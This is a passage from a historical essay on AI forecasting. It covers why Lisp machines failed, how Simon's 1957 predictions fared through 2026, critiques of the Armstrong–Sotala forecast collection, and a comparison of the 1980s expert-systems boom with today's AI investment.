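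Cheaper workstations best explain why the Lisp machine business failed, since they affected all four companies at once. Bad management cannot be the main cause, because Texas Instruments and Xerox also failed in this market, and both were large, experienced companies that did not depend on Lisp machines to survive. Tom Knight, another founder of Symbolics, told Phillips that the company never had better than mediocre management but would probably have struggled anyway. Better managers might have turned Symbolics into a software company in time, but it would have been a smaller one, because interest in Lisp was also falling.

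### What the hype added

Lisp machines might well have lost to workstations even if nobody had exaggerated what AI could do. Japan's Fifth Generation project built its special hardware with government funding and did not depend on American customers' enthusiasm, but that hardware also lost its speed advantage to ordinary workstations. Both cases show how hard it is for a specialised computer to stay ahead of general-purpose chips that sell in much larger numbers.

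The hype affected how large the Lisp machine companies grew and how badly they fell. Phillips writes that many corporations bought Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them. A consultant at Arthur D. Little told Zorpette in 1988 that people had greatly underestimated the training needed. These customers had little reason to buy a second machine, but their orders made the market look larger than it was. In 1986 Symbolics signed its ten-year leases on the assumption that growth would continue. With realistic expectations, it might have remained a small supplier to research laboratories, which Withington thought had always been roughly its market.

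The machines' commercial failure is also poor evidence about whether human-level AI was possible. They ran large Lisp programs quickly and helped people write them, as their designers had promised, but a faster computer could not supply the knowledge that expert systems lacked. Symbolics' operating system outlasted the company's hardware. By 1999 it could run on a DEC workstation, using software that emulated the Symbolics processor at about the speed of the original chips.

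## How the forecasts turned out and what later studies make of them

None of Simon's four predictions had come true by November 1967, when their ten-year deadline passed. Computers have since done what two of them describe, one about 30 years late and the other about 59. The other two are harder to judge because their wording is open to interpretation.

### Simon's four predictions for 1967

#### The chess champion

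IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, the first time a machine had defeated a reigning world champion in a six-game match, according to Scientific American. The chess prediction came true 29 and a half years late by the natural standard, a match victory over the best human player.

Simon had said that a computer would be the champion unless the rules barred it from competing, and Deep Blue never held the title. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list message, set out all four predictions and prompted an argument about this one. Lee Daniel Crocker replied that IBM had written Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a championship. The objection is fair, since a champion has to beat many opponents, but it only delays the date when computers became good enough to win the title. In 2006 Deep Fritz,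 running on an ordinary computer, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik, and people have not been serious competition for the best programs since.

The prediction came true, but this gave little support to the theory behind it. Simon had expected a successful chess machine to reveal the core of human thought. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that computers mastered chess only with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks and no plausible connection to human thinking. In a set of articles on the match (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata were more hopeful about the techniques, expecting powerful applications to come from Deep Blue.

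#### The important new theorem

Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. The computer checked more than a thousand cases, but the conjecture dated from 1852 and the two mathematicians had devised the strategy. In 1996 a program by William McCune came closer by finding its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s and concerns which equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. Specialists cared about the result, but few mathematicians would have called it important.

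The AI proofs of late 2026 were clearly important. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

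People had posed both problems, so one could still object that the machines discovered only the proofs. Matrix multiplication is a better answer to this objection because the result itself was a surprise. The number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices is about *n* raised to some power, and many researchers expected the lowest possible power to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that it is 9/4. The prediction therefore came true by 2026 at the latest, 59 years after Simon's deadline, or 29 years after it if the Robbins conjecture counts as important enough.

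#### Music and psychology

The prediction about music could reasonably count as fulfilled if several established critics judged a piece to have considerable aesthetic value, knowing that a program had composed it. The one competent judge whom Simon mentioned in 1957 does not meet this standard, and neither do tests in which listeners merely fail to recognise a computer's work. The composer David Cope wrote a program that recombined patterns from existing scores, and in 1997 an audience in Oregon took one of its imitations for real Bach. That might count by a looser standard, again about 30 years late. But an imitation can be convincing because Bach's style is good, and Cope chose which of the program's pieces people heard. Haigh describes musical works by later neural networks as startlingly realistic, which is also a judgement about imitation. The prediction is undecided by the stricter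 standard.

The psychology prediction covered both theories written as programs and qualitative statements about what programs are like. The second category is so broad that the prediction is hard to refute. For example, a theory that memory has short-term and long-term stores could count, since it treats the mind as an information-processing system. Many theories of memory, attention and problem solving have taken this form since the 1960s.

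Simon meant something more exact. In a letter quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he denied that describing the mind as a computer was a metaphor and wrote, "I regard the programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories." He compared them to systems of equations in physics. If most theories in all of psychology have to meet that standard, the prediction failed and still has not come true. Theories of personality, mental illness and social behaviour mostly consist of verbal claims or statistical relations between measurements, and nobody can run them as programs.

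| Prediction | Standard | Result | Delay after 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Beats the reigning champion in a match | Met in 1997 | 30 years |
| New theorem | Finds and proves a result that mathematicians consider important | Met by 2026 | 59 years |
| Admired music | Several critics praise it, knowing its origin | Undecided | |
| Theories as programs | True of most theories in all branches of psychology | Not met | |

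In 1998 Simon called the four predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology, though only the one about chess had clearly come true by then. His verdict makes sense if he was judging the direction of research rather than the dates. But people who grade their own forecasts may be generous. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked volunteers to assess predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

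### "Any work that a man can do" in 2026

Simon forecast that machines would be technically capable of any human work by 1980, and 46 years after that date they still are not. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine have also passed, as has the generation Minsky allowed in 1967. Respondents to the 1972 survey did better as a group. Those who expected adult human intelligence in computers by 2022 were wrong, but the 42% who chose a later date may still prove right.

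The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) is one of the more direct measures of how much human work machines can now do. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that professionals were paid to complete, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

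This rise in about a year is much faster than anything the early forecasters could point to. The score may understate progress by Simon's standard in one respect. He wrote of machines in the plural, so a project that Claude fails would still count if another system could do it.

But the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver through a computer, one project at a time. It leaves out nursing, plumbing and operating the earth-moving equipment that Simon mentioned. It also leaves out much of an ordinary office job, such as remembering what a client wanted last year, settling a dispute between colleagues or noticing that a manager has asked for the wrong thing.

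Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work to get closer to the demands of a real job. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. One small organisation's tasks are also a narrow sample, but the two results together are enough to judge Simon's forecast. He predicted that machines would be able to do all human work, but they can do only part of it, though that part is large and growing.

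### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

A few famous forecasts do not show how well experts in general predict AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found the predictions by searching the literature since 1950. Both were at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

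The forecasts came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. Some forecasts were about machines slightly below or far above human level. He left their dates unchanged because he thought there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

Assigning a date to phrases such as "during this century" required a judgement. For example, Good said in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, which gives 1982 if read as a range and represented by its midpoint, or 2000 if read as a deadline.

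Armstrong and Sotala then compared the dates and found little agreement, with expert forecasts often fifty years apart. Many forecasts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, including 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The distributions of expert and non-expert forecasts looked almost the same, as did that of the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed.

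They also tested the popular explanation that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate how long the forecaster was likely to live for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death, which gives the explanation little support.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect experts to do badly. Studies of expertise find that people learn to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon discover whether they were right. A chess player gets such feedback in every game, but somebody who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for it. Some forecasts did not rest on an explicit argument. Armstrong and Sotala list Good's guess of 1978 and one by Armstrong himself among those based only on the forecaster's feelings.

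The paper also distinguishes between grind and insight. People can often estimate how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but nobody knows when somebody will have a new idea. Forecasts based on the growth of computer power treat AI as grind, usually without showing that it needs no new ideas. The paper's example of insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, which it suggests was unlikely to happen soon because the problem had been open for so long.

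Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, which is evidence that both groups were guessing in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that this similarity does not show the groups were equally accurate, because nearly all the predicted dates were still in the future. They call the cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years only "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range.

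The resemblance to past failures is even weaker evidence. A forecast could count as failed in 2012 only if its date had passed. If two people in 1965 had guessed 20 and 60 years with equally little reason, only the 20-year guess would have counted as failed. Because of this selection, the group of failed forecasts leans towards short horizons.

### Where the forecasts in the collection came from

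Muehlhauser raised a more basic objection in 2016. He examined a later version of the collection, published by the research group AI Impacts, which contained 65 forecasts by individuals. Three groups had supplied 46 of them, or 71%:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who came together in the 1990s | 18 |
| People interviewed by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
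| Everyone else | 19 |

Muehlhauser's own figure for everyone else is 29, but that would bring the total to 75.

The futurists discussed the subject on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who did, so their 18 forecasts were not independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. But they answered much the same questions within about two years, so the 23 interviews are more like one survey than a set of independent forecasts.

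The search may also have been biased. The contractors who assembled the collection worked with MIRI. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, and it had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Contractors who knew machine-learning researchers better might have found different forecasts. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that were missing from the collection. He also warned that many entries came from secondary sources, which he had often found inaccurate, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the data.

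If he is right that the sample is poor, Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years away becomes doubtful. But that is no reason to trust the experts more, since they still lack feedback and their forecasts still disagree by decades, so most of the forecasts must be badly wrong whatever happens.

### Whether past failures count against present forecasts

People often argue that experts have predicted human-level AI before and were wrong, so they are probably wrong again. This argument has some merit, since Simon and Minsky knew more about AI than almost anyone else and still got the dates wrong. It would be unwise to accept a forecast today merely because a leading researcher makes it.

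The record looks worse than it was because people remember the boldest forecasts. Most early publications about AI gave no date. The quotation that *Life* attributed to Minsky is still repeated, although he denied it, while the 1972 survey, in which long estimates were common, is much less famous. Even careful writers exaggerate the forecasts. Haigh writes in his 2025 column that in 1960 Simon predicted superhuman intelligence within a decade, but Simon had allowed twenty years and had written about machines doing human work.

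There were also few independent failures. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy all attended the Dartmouth meeting and based their hopes on the same handful of programs. When Minsky made his forecast in 1961, he mentioned that Simon and his colleagues agreed. If all four made the same mistake about heuristic search, it should be counted as one failure.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether failed forecasts were independent. If *n* independent attempts have produced *s* successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next one at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 15 failures, the chance is 1/17, or about 6%. If those 15 amount to only two independent failures, it is 1/4, or 25%. Neither number is a serious estimate for AI, because forecasts of a single event are not repeated trials with a fixed chance of success. But the example shows that counting related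 forecasts separately can make the evidence against the next forecast look stronger than it is.

A more serious problem is that until human-level AI first arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, whether the arrival is one year away or a hundred. A long list of failures therefore rules out the dates on the list but gives little evidence about the next predicted date.

Chess shows how a record of failed forecasts can mislead. By 1996 people had been wrongly predicting a computer champion for decades. That year Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue, and Drew McDermott, who had mocked the excitement over GPS, told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. McDermott admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he was wrong within about a year.

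Simon's dates for chess and the theorem were wrong, but computers later achieved both goals. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi has suggested that Simon may likewise have been right about machines doing any human work, "even if his timing was off". The failure to reach that goal by 1980 does not show that it is impossible. Success at chess and the theorem does not prove that it is possible either, since each required one narrow ability and doing any human work requires all of them.

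Past failures are weaker evidence against current forecasts because people now base their forecasts on different methods and evidence. Simon based his on programs that searched with hand-written heuristics. Current systems learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and a single model can write software, prove theorems and complete freelance projects.

The new evidence has also made some recent doubts out of date. For his 2025 column, Haigh changed a few words in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors and should then switch to another. ChatGPT gave bad advice on all six of his variations. In one, the host opened a door and revealed the car, yet ChatGPT still advised switching to a different closed door. Haigh concluded that it was faking its reasoning, and he thought that writing one word at a time made new ideas and insights unlikely.

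His test suited the ChatGPT of that time, but the broader conclusion has not held up. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

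Forecasters can still repeat the old mistake of inferring too much from success on problems whose answers are easy to check. The Logic Theorist worked on such problems, since a proof has a definite goal and a computer can check it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Epoch AI's results also suggest such a gap.

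If there is a wide gap between success in mathematics and general ability, predicting the second from the first repeats the first-step fallacy. Scores on the Remote Labor Index give reason to doubt that gap, because freelance projects are less tidy than proofs and models have improved at them very quickly. The speed at which models improve at open-ended work is therefore much better evidence about present forecasts than Simon's mistake.

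Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 paper plausibly concluded that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked more reliable at the time than the criticisms of an outsider such as Dreyfus, although Dreyfus came closer to the truth. Since even a careful reader could have trusted the wrong source, it is sensible to allow a wider range of dates for human-level AI, both earlier and later.

### The expert-systems boom and the present one

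Comparisons between the 1980s and the present mostly concern money and use, and do not depend on when human-level AI might arrive. Senator makes the most detailed comparison, treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as another way of capturing knowledge. In both booms one technique came to dominate research, companies rushed to try it, and it needed special hardware.

The scale is very different:

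| | Expert systems | Present boom |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in one year | About $1 billion (1985) | More than $252 billion by companies (2024) |
| Money raised by leading companies | $72 million by four companies in total (by 1986) | About $81 billion in Anthropic's share offering alone (November 2026) |
| Papers at the main American AI conference with the technique in their titles | 8 (1980) | 264 (2025) |

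Prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2024, so the investment was still more than 80 times as large in real terms. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Interest at the conference grew suddenly. Senator found only one title mentioning large language models in 2022, two in 2023 and 72 in 2024.

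Many more organisations also use the technology now. Inference had about 300 client firms in 1989. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. EconoFact notes that people and companies have adopted chatbots much faster than earlier kinds of computing.

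#### Where the analogy holds

AI is widely used, but most companies have not yet profited much from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing.

In the 1980s, many expert systems worked well but fell out of use for managerial reasons. Kapoor and colleagues expect something similar on a larger scale. They argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out how testing could become faster, whereas many people treat the delay as the end of the discussion.

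Haigh also expects investors to be disappointed, even if the technology succeeds. Railways transformed the United States in the nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company. The internet became as important as its investors had hoped, and Cisco's sales and profits later grew, yet by 2025 the company was no longer among the fifty most valuable. There are already signs of uncertainty about AI companies. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. The article's headline described OpenAI's revenue growth rate as "reportedly stagnating".

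#### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference is how the systems get their knowledge. People had to enter an expert system's knowledge by hand, which was the main reason the market stayed small. A language model learns from existing text, so a customer starts with a program that already contains some knowledge of banking, medicine and law, rather than with an empty shell. But Senator points out that nobody has checked all this knowledge and that people can hardly inspect how the model stores it.

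The hardware comparison is also misleading. Symbolics' Lisp machines lost to processors that other companies made in far greater quantities. AI chips now come from some of the richest companies in the world, above all Nvidia, and Senator notes that they work as part of ordinary computing systems. Cheaper chips may still hurt particular manufacturers, but a mass-market product is unlikely to fail for the reason Lisp machines did.

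A third difference could make a downturn worse for research. Haigh describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic and government-funded, and present AI as mostly commercial and investor-funded. In *Between the Booms*, his 2024 column for the same magazine, he found no evidence that established professors left AI in large numbers after the expert-systems market collapsed, although grants became harder to get. Many leading researchers have since moved to companies. If investors lost confidence now, fewer of these researchers would have a university post to protect their work.

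#### Three ways a boom can end

Senator describes three possible endings. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, enthusiasm declines slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In what he calls explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely ending, but does not rule out an explosion.

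Senator's categories combine a technology's effect on the world with its investors' returns, which don't always go together. The internet transformed the world, but many of its early investors lost their money. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative even though they became part of ordinary life. AI could do the same despite a financial crash, so a fall in share prices would be poor evidence that the technology had reached its limits.

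The failure of one technique would not settle whether human-level AI is possible. Haigh showed in a 2024 column that the collapse of expert systems left more room for other approaches. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. During those years researchers turned to methods that learned from data. An IBM group had already trained a speech recogniser partly on 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had digitised while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the recogniser could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. Neural networks, which AI textbooks of the time had dropped, were reading cheques for banks by 1996. Much of this work took place outside the best-known AI laboratories, and the systems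 of the present boom grew out of it.
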